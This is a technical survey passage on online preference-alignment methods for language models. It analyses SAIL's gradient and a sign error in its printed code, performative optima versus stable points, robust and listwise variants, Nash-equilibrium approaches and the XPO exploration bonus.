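The parameters $\theta$ now appear in two places: in the implicit rewards and in the probabilities of the sampled responses. Write $h$ for the implicit-reward gap between winner and loser, and $F = \log \sigma(h)$ for the quantity inside the expectation. For one prompt, $J$ is a sum over pairs of

$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x) \times F,$$

averaged over the labeller's possible choices. The product rule gives one gradient term for each place where $\theta$ appears.

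As before, let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the winner and the loser. Differentiating $F$ while holding the sampling probabilities fixed gives the DPO term:

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-h)\,(u_w - u_l)\big].$$

This is the update of ordinary DPO on fresh responses.

Differentiating the probabilities while holding $F$ fixed gives the sampling term. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, it is also an average over sampled pairs:

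$$\mathbb{E}\big[F\,(u_w + u_l)\big].$$

The SAIL paper prints the winner's gradient twice in this formula, but the line before it requires one gradient for each response. An outside labeller's choice does not depend on $\theta$, so the formula has no third term. When the policy labels its own responses, its parameters also affect the labels, and SAIL adds another term for this effect.

The appendix of *PARL* had already split the gradient into a part for fitting the reward and a part for the policy's changing behaviour. The second part still contains the inverse Hessian in PARL, but in SAIL it can be computed from just the gradients of log-probabilities, which DPO computes anyway.

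### What the sampling term does to a response

$F$ is the logarithm of a probability, so it is always negative. A step that increases $J$ therefore pushes down the log-probability of both sampled responses, the winner and the loser. The push is strongest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and weakest when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

For a single pair, this push can be much stronger than the DPO term's. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the two responses have equal implicit rewards, the DPO term pushes the winner up and the loser down with strength 0.05, while the sampling term pushes both down with strength 0.69. Whenever $\beta$ is at most 1, the two terms together push the winner down in every pair, because $-\log \sigma(h)$ is always larger than $\sigma(-h)$.

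This does not mean that every response becomes less likely, since the probabilities must still add up to one. Averaged over the policy's own responses, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, so subtracting a constant $b$ from $F$ leaves the average sampling term unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F - b)\,(u_w + u_l)\big].$$

The effect of the sampling term is easier to see if $b$ is the average of $F$ for the prompt. The term lowers the probability of responses that tend to appear in pairs with above-average loss and raises it for those whose pairs tend to have below-average loss. This moves the policy towards responses whose comparisons the policy already predicts well.

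When training starts at the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has $F = -\ln 2$ and the sampling term averages exactly zero. An estimate from a small batch is still noisy. Ding and colleagues multiply the term by a tunable coefficient but do not subtract a constant to reduce this noise. The derivation gives a coefficient of 1, but their best small-model runs with newly generated responses used 0.2 or 0.3. They also mix generated responses with an existing dataset, so their training does not follow the gradient of $J$ exactly.

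### Is it exploration?

Ding and colleagues interpret the sampling term as a form of exploration. They argue that $F$ is largest when the two responses are "as diverse as possible", so the term encourages the policy to generate varied responses. This is partly true because two identical responses always have $F = -\ln 2$, which is lower than for a pair the policy ranks correctly, so the term can discourage repetition.

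However, $F$ measures the gap in implicit reward between two responses, not how much their content differs. Two very different responses with equal implicit rewards get the same $F$ as two identical ones. If the policy strongly favours the wrong response, $F$ is lower still. The table shows the consequences in the two-answer example, again with $\beta = 1$, an even reference policy and a labeller who prefers A 80% of the time. Its third and fourth columns give the rate at which $J$ rises with the log-odds of A, so a positive number means a push towards A. For comparison, the loss on a pair of identical answers is always 0.69.

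| Policy's probability of A | Average loss on pairs with both answers | DPO term | Sampling term | Sampling term's effect on the share of such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.03 | +0.210 | −0.057 | Lowers it |
| 50% | 0.69 | +0.150 | 0 | None |
| 70% | 0.53 | +0.042 | −0.028 | Raises it |
| 99% | 0.93 | −0.0038 | +0.0046 | Lowers it |

At 70%, the exploration reading holds. The policy ranks the answers correctly, pairs containing both answers have a low loss, and the sampling term makes those pairs more common. At 30%, the policy favours the wrong answer, and comparisons between A and B are most needed to correct it. The sampling term makes those comparisons rarer and cancels about a quarter of the DPO term's push towards A. At 99%, the policy is overconfident, and the sampling term again reduces the comparisons that would reveal this.

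With more than two answers, the sampling term also disfavours responses that divide the labeller. The lowest possible average loss is 0.69 when the labeller is split evenly between two responses, and 0.33 when the split is 90–10. A policy can therefore improve $J$ by writing responses that make comparisons more predictable. Methods designed for exploration usually do the opposite. Christiano and colleagues, for example, asked people about the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. "Preference for predictable comparisons" would therefore describe the sampling term better than "exploration".

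The last row of the table also shows that $J$ is harder to optimise than the offline loss. In that row, the sampling term slightly outweighs the DPO term, so gradient ascent moves a policy at 99% even further from the labeller's 80%. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* proves that its offline loss is convex, and so has no inferior local minima, for log-linear policies, a simple class whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalisation. It also notes that convexity does not hold in general once the policy generates the responses.

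*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* proves only that a stochastic gradient method for the SAIL objective approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may not be the optimum, and even the optimum may not be the desired policy. The result covers log-linear policies with a finite set of responses and assumes that the objective is smooth.

### A discrepancy in the printed code

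Appendix A of the SAIL paper gives demonstration code for the sampling term. The code uses gradient hooks, small functions that modify a gradient as it passes backwards through the network. Ding and colleagues attach them to the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, close to the end of the computation, so they add very little overhead.

The training program minimises a loss, so it needs the gradient of $-J$. Let $g$ be the gradient that arrives from the DPO loss at the log-probability of a response $y$, and let $c$ be the coefficient of the sampling term. According to the derivation, the hook should return

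$$g - c \log \sigma(h).$$

Since $\log \sigma(h)$ is negative, this makes the gradient larger. The optimiser moves against the gradient and so lowers the log-probability of $y$, as the sampling term requires. The printed hook instead returns

$$g - c\,\frac{\log \sigma(h)}{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The numerator and denominator are both negative, so the fraction is positive and the hook makes the gradient smaller. The optimiser then raises the log-probability of $y$. For a response with a log-probability of −100 and a pair with equal implicit rewards, the derived formula adds $0.69c$ to the gradient, while the printed code subtracts $0.0069c$, so the code's term has the wrong sign and a hundredth of the intended size. The term is too small for any response with a log-probability below −1, which includes nearly all responses of more than a few words.

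*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* supports the derived sign. Its online method extends SAIL to longer lists, and its descent step adds the positive loss multiplied by the gradients of the log-probabilities, with no division. The SAIL appendix also includes code for the extra term that arises when the policy labels its own responses, and that code does match its formula.

The appendix does not explain the division, which may come from the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Dividing by the probability $\pi$ would be correct if the hook acted on the probability itself, but the hook acts on the log-probability.

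The code as printed in the appendix would slightly reinforce whatever the policy had just generated. For responses of similar log-probability, the reinforcement would be strongest in the pairs that the policy ranked worst. Ding and colleagues may not have used this code in their experiments, because they also link to a separate code release that may differ from it.

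## Whether the two-level objective has the right solution

In the two-answer example, SAIL's objective $J$ is simple enough to write out in full, and its maximum is not at the target policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers A. As before, $\beta = 1$, the reference policy is even, and the labeller prefers A 80% of the time. The implicit-reward gap between A and B is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the policy in effect predicts that A will win with probability $p$. Two independent draws give the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and such a pair contributes $-\ln 2$ under any policy. The other pairs contain both answers. Together they give

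$$J(p) = -\ln 2\,\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big) + 2p(1-p)\,\big(0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln(1-p)\big).$$

This function peaks near $p = 0.72$, where its value is about −0.622. At the target, $p = 0.80$, it is about −0.631. Gradient ascent on $J$ from the reference policy would therefore stop at 72%.

With unlimited data, repeated DPO on fresh samples instead reaches 80% in a single round and stays there. Each round draws pairs from the current policy and then treats them as fixed. Pairs of identical answers add the same $\ln 2$ to the loss of every candidate policy, so only the mixed pairs affect the fit, and $0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln(1-p)$ is largest at exactly $p = 0.80$. The result is the same whichever policy drew the pairs, provided it sometimes gives each answer.

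### Lowering the loss by changing the pairs

The difference comes from a standard identity. Suppose the labeller prefers one response with probability $P$ and the policy predicts probability $s$. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-\big[P \ln s + (1-P)\ln(1-s)\big] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, s).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the label is, and even a perfect prediction cannot bring the expected loss below it. The KL term measures how far the prediction $s$ is from the labeller's $P$, and is zero when $s = P$. If the pairs are fixed, training can reduce only the KL term. If the policy also generates the pairs, training can reduce the average entropy as well, by making pairs with predictable labels more common.

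The misfit is zero at the target policy and grows only with the square of a small step away from it. The average entropy usually changes in proportion to the step, so some small step improves $J$ unless the entropy has zero gradient at the target.

In the example, moving from 80% to 72% increases the share of mixed pairs from 32% to 40%. Their labels have an entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the coin-toss label on two copies of one answer, so the average entropy falls from 0.631 to 0.615. The misfit rises from 0 to only 0.007. A smaller $\beta$ increases the discrepancy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is almost 100%, but $J$ peaks at 81.5%, because a policy at the target hardly ever produces a mixed pair.

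One could object that identical pairs cause the whole problem, and that two long responses are almost never identical. Dropping identical pairs does fix the two-answer example, because only one kind of pair is left and the policy cannot change the mix of pairs.

Excluding identical pairs does not fix the problem in an example with three answers. Suppose C is exactly as good as B, so the labeller prefers A to either of them 80% of the time and is evenly split between B and C. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the target gives A two thirds of the probability and B and C one sixth each. But $J$ has a local peak where A gets about 69%, with a value of −0.521 compared with −0.522 at the target. $J$ is highest, at −0.500, for a policy that answers A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never, even though C is as good as B. Dropping C removes every comparison between B and C, whose labels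 were unpredictable.

### Stable points and optimal points

Research on performative prediction has names for the two solutions. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about itself:

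$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it brings about, with that data held fixed:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model can differ from the optimal one even for a coin toss, if the coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time. That forecast is inaccurate, but it makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared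 error is 0.183 instead of 0.188.

SAIL's maximum of 72% is a performative optimum in this sense, and the 80% from repeated DPO is a stable point. This comparison is a new calculation, not a published result.

Work on performative prediction often treats the optimum as a better goal than the stable point. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that look for the optimum directly. This makes sense for a bank, which loses money when its forecasts are wrong. In RLHF, developers minimise the preference loss only to recover the labeller's preferences, and a policy that lowers the loss by avoiding hard comparisons has not learned those preferences any better. The stable point is therefore the better goal when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can represent the target.

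Stability alone is not enough, however. In the two-answer example, a policy that always gives the same answer, whether A or B, is also stable, because all its pairs are identical and every policy fits them equally well. Retraining finds the target only if the sampler can still produce both answers.

Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data does not change too sharply as the model changes. They also show that it can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In the two-answer example, retraining does converge, because the best fit in each round is the same whatever the previous policy was.

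### Does ignoring the dependence bias alignment?

Ding and colleagues motivate SAIL with the opposite concern, arguing that existing online methods ignore how the responses depend on the reward and that this leads to "biased alignment". Chakraborty and colleagues had already said that ignoring this dependence gives "an incorrect objective" for learning the reward. In their introduction, Ding and colleagues also promise a procedure that provably converges to the ground truth, but the body of the paper contains no theorem showing this.

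The claim is wrong if the reward model can represent the labeller's true rewards and the sampler gives every response some probability. The true reward gaps then minimise the misfit on every pair, so they remain the best fit however the sampler weights the pairs. The estimate is therefore consistent, meaning that it approaches the true gaps as the data grows. The sampler still affects how much data is needed, which is a good reason to choose it carefully, but ignoring the dependence introduces no bias.

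The situation changes if no reward model in the class matches the labeller, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a labeller likes medium-length answers best, but the reward model's score can only rise or fall steadily with length. Training on comparisons between short and medium answers would make the score rise with length, and training on comparisons between medium and long answers would make it fall. Neither reward is correct in general, and which one fits better depends on the answers the policy currently writes. A policy retrained on its own answers might alternate between writing too much and too little from one round to the next.

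*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the case where the reward model is misspecified. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the supervised fine-tuned policy's responses is then generally not the best one for the responses the policy generates later in training, so the policy can converge to the wrong solution.

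Their correction needs no new responses or labels. It reweights each old pair by how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is to produce it than the fine-tuned policy $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ was:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The labeller's preference probability appears in both the old and the new distribution, so it cancels. In principle, the reward model would need refitting after every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 100,000 samples before refitting the reward model with the new weights and continuing training. They also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate there.

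A small demonstration directly supports the theory. Each action was a point on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the bumpy true reward everywhere. Standard PPO stalled, while the reweighted version came close to the best policy in three stages.

In the language-model experiments, a large reward model replaced human labellers. It compared the policy's summaries of online posts with reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages of the corrected method. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. The gains on chatbot prompts were smaller, at about three or four percentage points.

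These experiments give weaker support to the reweighting itself. In a test with one run per setting, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the new KL reference. The weights were also close to 1, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001 to reduce noise, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.014.

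In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the more expensive remedy of collecting new labels in every round. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and training much smaller reward models to imitate it. The small reward models became more accurate with each round, especially when trained on the data from all rounds so far. Gains shrank after the third round for most variants, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. None of these loops included a sampling term, so reward models can improve without one.

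Misspecification is a good argument for fitting the reward to the current policy's responses, but it does not follow that the policy should also learn to produce responses that are easier to fit. In the length example, a policy could lower SAIL's loss by writing only short and medium answers, which a reward that rises steadily with length ranks correctly. The reward model would still be as wrong about long answers as before. Ding and colleagues' main comparisons are with offline DPO, so they do not separate the benefit of the sampling term from the benefit of fresh responses.

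### Where SAIL's objective is concave

Wu and colleagues ask a different question, in a paper published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They take SAIL's objective as given and ask whether gradient ascent can find its maximum. This is easy if the objective is strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A slightly weaker property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is enough for fast convergence:

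$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J^*$ is the best value in the permitted region and $\mu$ is positive. The gradient can then be small only where the objective is close to its best value, so the method cannot get stuck on a poor plateau.

The analysis assumes log-linear policies whose feature vectors have length at most 1. It also assumes that every direction in parameter space changes the policy's response probabilities by a minimum amount. Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that $J$ is strongly concave within a radius $B$ of the starting parameters if

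$$\beta B < 0.174 \quad \text{(approximately)}.$$

The proof splits the curvature of $J$ into four parts. One part works against concavity, and its bound grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the loss on badly predicted pairs can grow.

The permitted region is very small. Implicit-reward gaps within it are at most $2\beta B$, or about 0.35, so the policy cannot predict a label with more than 59% confidence. In the two-answer example, the region contains only policies that give A a probability between 41% and 59%, which excludes both SAIL's maximum at 72% and the target at 80%.

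The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Direct calculation shows that $J$ in this example is concave in the log-odds of A when the probability of A is between about 39% and 86%. Outside that range, it has local minima near 14% and 99%. A policy below the lower minimum would move towards always answering B, even though the labeller usually prefers A. Training that starts at the reference policy avoids this problem here, but the example shows that some restriction on the starting point is necessary.

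### The penalty that restores concavity

To extend the guarantee, Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = J(\theta) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

They call it a reverse KL penalty. It is a KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty, so it averages over the reference policy's responses. For log-linear policies, the penalty adds curvature of exactly the kind that $J$ lacks, and a large enough $\gamma$ makes the whole permitted region strongly concave. With the constant chosen in their appendix, the condition becomes

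$$\gamma > 4\Big[e^{2\beta B} - \ln\big(2 + e^{2\beta B} + e^{-2\beta B}\big)\Big].$$

The required penalty grows exponentially with the radius. To include policies that predict a label with 80% confidence, $2\beta B$ must reach $\ln 4$, which requires $\gamma$ to exceed about 8.7. With a penalty that strong, the best policy in the two-answer example gives A a probability of 52%. The language-model tests that most closely match the theory used $\gamma$ values of at most 0.1, and a value of 0.1 raises the guaranteed limit on $\beta B$ only from 0.174 to 0.184. A weak penalty may still help training, but the theorem does little to explain why.

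The penalty also does not move the maximum towards the target. In the example, setting $\gamma = 0.1$ moves the maximum from 72% to 69%. Wu and colleagues bound how far the penalised maximum can be from the maximum of $J$, but the maximum of $J$ is itself not at the target there.

On four simulated robot tasks, the penalised method outperformed plain SAIL by margins ranging from 0.09 standard deviations for keeping a two-legged figure standing to 0.87 for making it walk.

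### Convergence rates and their assumptions

The theory measures efficiency by the number of samples needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues take their benchmark from Gaur and colleagues' 2025 paper *On the Sample Complexity Bounds in Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as the first such analysis of general two-level problems in the style of RLHF. Its rate is roughly $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many samples. The rate covers convergence only to a stationary point.

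For the penalised objective, Wu and colleagues prove that reaching a stationary point takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples and approaching the best value in the permitted region takes roughly $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(\varepsilon^{-1})$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples in the first case and slightly more than twice as many in the second. Their comparison table lists plain SAIL at $\varepsilon^{-3}$, using the general benchmark, but in their appendix they prove $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for SAIL without the penalty. The faster rate for stationary points therefore comes from SAIL's reduction to one level, and only the global guarantee needs the penalty.

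These rates also require assuming that the gradient changes smoothly and that the sampled gradients are correct on average. Wu and colleagues can derive a smoothness constant $L$ from the policy class, but find it "too large to establish a meaningful global convergence rate", so they assume a smaller one.

That assumption is demanding for the global rate. The printed bound multiplies the error at each step by

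$$\frac{L}{\mu}\big(1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2 L^2\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Even with the best $\eta$, this factor is below 1 only if $L/\mu$ is below about 1.62, which means that the objective must curve almost equally in every direction. The problem looks repairable. Another theorem in the appendix bounds the distance to the best parameters without this restriction, and it gives the same rate as long as the best parameters lie inside the permitted region and not on its edge.

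### A missing term in the algorithm

The assumption about correct gradients does not fit the algorithm as printed. In each step, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, obtains labels, computes the average of $\log \sigma$ of the implicit-reward gap, subtracts the penalty, and differentiates the result. Ordinary differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it gives the DPO term and the penalty's gradient but not the sampling term.

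Wu and colleagues include the sampling term when they derive the gradient in their appendix. The convergence proof depends on this term, because without it the average gradient is not the gradient of $J_\gamma$. Their pseudocode omits the term, though their released code may include it.

The omission changes where training stops. The printed update is on-policy DPO with an extra penalty, so with $\gamma = 0$ it reaches the target in the two-answer example. The table gives the stopping points when gradients are exact and training starts at the reference policy.

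| Update | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| DPO on fresh samples | 80% |
| SAIL's full gradient | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues' printed update, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 74% |
| Full gradient of the penalised objective, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 69% |
| Full gradient of the penalised objective, $\gamma = 8.7$ | 52% |

Leaving out the term brings the policy closer to the labeller's preferences in this example, but the convergence theorem then does not cover the printed algorithm.

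The paper's labels come from outside the policy, although its title includes the term "self-improving". Its proofs rely on preference probabilities that do not depend on $\theta$, so they do not apply to the version of SAIL in which the policy labels its own responses.

### Unreliable labellers and longer rankings

Labels from outside may also be wrong. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* replaces SAIL's loss with its worst value over all labellers whose preference probabilities are within $\rho$ of the nominal labeller's. The worst case has a simple formula. For a pair with implicit-reward gap $h$, the expected loss changes by $h$ for each unit of change in the preference probability. Shifting that probability by $\rho$ in the unfavourable direction therefore adds $\rho|h|$, and the robust loss is

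$$-J(\theta) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|\Big].$$

The extra term penalises confident predictions because a labeller's mistake could give them a high loss. The formula requires every nominal preference probability to lie between $\rho$ and $1-\rho$, but it does not depend on the log-linear assumption.

Making SAIL robust to labelling errors does not remove the effect of the moving data. With $\rho = 0.1$ in the two-answer example, the worst-case labeller prefers A only 70% of the time. DPO on fresh samples labelled with those preferences would settle at 70%, while the robust SAIL objective peaks at 67%. The paper's guarantee of reaching a near-stationary point has a rate of roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and includes ordinary SAIL as the case $\rho = 0$.

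*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* applies a similar idea to rankings of $K$ responses. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down and chooses each next response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model. The robust loss assumes that the observed ranking may be wrong with probability up to $\rho$:

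$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} \ell.$$

Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings. The worst ranking lists the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest, so we can find it by sorting them instead of checking every ranking.

With log-linear policies and fixed lists of responses, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples bring the policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. If the current policy generates the lists, a similar number of samples guarantees only a near-stationary point.

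## Other attempts at a common formulation

Researchers have also tried to unify online RLHF without a two-level optimization problem. Some look for a policy that no other policy can beat. Others treat training as a search for good responses with as few labels as possible, and still others describe each round as a short step from the latest policy. The resulting algorithms often resemble iterative DPO but do not all lead to the same policy.

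### A game between policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two responses together and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Averaging this over the responses of two policies gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the rate at which one policy beats the other. The objective is

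$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic, as long as it can randomize its responses.

Munos and colleagues construct a population whose collective preferences are cyclic, although no individual member's are. In a version with round numbers, 35% of people always prefer answer A to B, another 35% always prefer B to C, and the remaining 30% always prefer C to A. Each group picks at random on the other two pairs. A then beats B 67.5% of the time, B beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time.

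No reward function can represent cyclic preferences like these. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but the observed win rates require gaps of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.62.

A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs gives A a slightly higher reward than the others. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on it always answers A, and so loses to C 65% of the time. The Nash equilibrium policy answers A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%, and no other policy beats it.

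Iterative DPO may not converge. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy is uniform and fixed, and each round trains on unlimited new pairs and no old ones. If the policy mostly answers A, nearly all informative pairs include A. C is preferred to A, so the next policy answers C hundreds of times as often as A. Most informative pairs now include C, and B is preferred to C, so the following policy mostly answers B. The one after that mostly answers A again. With $\beta = 1$, the rounds instead converge to a nearly uniform policy.

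SAIL's two-level problem has a different difficulty with this population: its objective $J$ can be higher for a policy that loses to a single answer than for the Nash equilibrium. With $\beta = 1$, $J$ is −0.694 at the equilibrium but −0.665 for a policy that answers A about two thirds of the time, B one third and C never. That policy's comparisons are more predictable, but C would beat it 54% of the time.

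### Algorithms for the game

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}, \qquad \tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta},$$

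where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The blend pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the exponential favours responses that often beat the blend. After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response, so the language-model version approximates the update with policy gradients.

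SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, drops the blend and the fixed reference. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$. To approximate this, the policy generates several responses per prompt, a preference model estimates how often each beats the others, and training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

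Unlike DPO's loss, SPPO's has a separate target for each response, so a response that usually wins should become more probable. SPPO's convergence theorem covers the average of all the policies from training, not the last one, which may keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Serving that average would take a lot of memory because it combines many language models.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) introduces DNO, which in each round uses a response's average win rate against the current policy as its reward. It then trains the new policy so that differences in implicit reward between responses match the differences in their win rates. The practical version is much closer to iterative DPO. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an annotator model scores several responses from the policy and one from a stronger teacher.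 Pairs with a large enough score difference go into ordinary DPO training, with the latest policy as the reference.

That shortcut gives up most of the reason for using a game. The theory can handle cycles because a response's win rate depends on its opponents. A score from a fixed rubric is the same against every opponent, so it cannot express a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also found that the practical method depends on other ingredients. In single runs, removing the teacher's responses, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs that the teacher won lowered win rates against GPT-4o by 6 to 10 percentage points.

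### A preference loss that is also a policy gradient

The game view does unite one DPO-like method with reinforcement learning exactly. Consider the online version of IPO, with pairs from the current policy. Let $p$ be 1 if $y$ beats $y'$ and 0 if it loses, and let $h$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. Up to a constant factor, the loss is $(h - p + \tfrac12)^2$. With the sampled responses held fixed, its gradient is proportional to

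$$\big(h + \tfrac12 - p\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big).$$

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is also a two-sample policy-gradient estimate. A step in the opposite direction to the estimate increases the win rate over the current policy minus the KL penalty. Like standard iterative DPO, online IPO leaves out the policy's effect on its own data, but it still follows the correct gradient for the game. With SAIL's sampling term added, it would no longer do so.

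Tiapkin and colleagues prove that online IPO converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. For weaker penalties, they propose Nash Prox, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy. In a synthetic game whose preferences no Bradley–Terry model fits, Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium and online DPO diverged.

With a 4-billion-parameter language model, the differences were much smaller. A separate judge model preferred Nash Prox to online DPO in 53.4% of comparisons. It preferred online DPO, which assumes a reward, to online IPO, which is designed for the game, in 52.8%. Either cycles were rare in this preference data or they had little effect on the overall win rates.

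The game can also change the target when preferences are not cyclic. In the two-answer example, A's average win rate against the policy is always 30 percentage points above B's. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the equilibrium odds of A are therefore $e^{0.3}$, so the policy answers A 57% of the time instead of the 80% that RLHF aims for. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always answers A.

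The game view largely leaves out how to learn the preferences themselves. The theory assumes the algorithm can query $P$ for any pair, and does not cover which comparisons would be most useful when labels are expensive.

### Exploration with few labels

Because labels are expensive, exploration methods treat online RLHF as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among options with unknown rewards and gets feedback only on those it tries. The target is still the optimum of the KL-regularised RLHF objective. Theorists measure success by the number of labels needed to get near that optimum, or by regret, which Chen and colleagues define as the reward lost during learning compared with an optimal policy.

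*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls sampling from the current policy "passive exploration" and proves that it can be very slow. Its example has two responses, and the reference policy almost never produces the better one. With a fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds, with one comparison per round.

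Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After labelling the pair, the algorithm computes

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{t} -\log\sigma(h_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)\right\},$$

where $h_i$ is the implicit-reward gap between winner and loser in round $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. The bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to write, so probability moves to less familiar ones.

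Suppose the reference policy gives A only 1%, and the first twenty comparisons are all between two copies of B. The DPO loss on these comparisons is the same for every policy, so minimizing it does not make A more likely. The bonus does, by making B less likely. Once A appears in a comparison, the label shows whether trying A was worthwhile.

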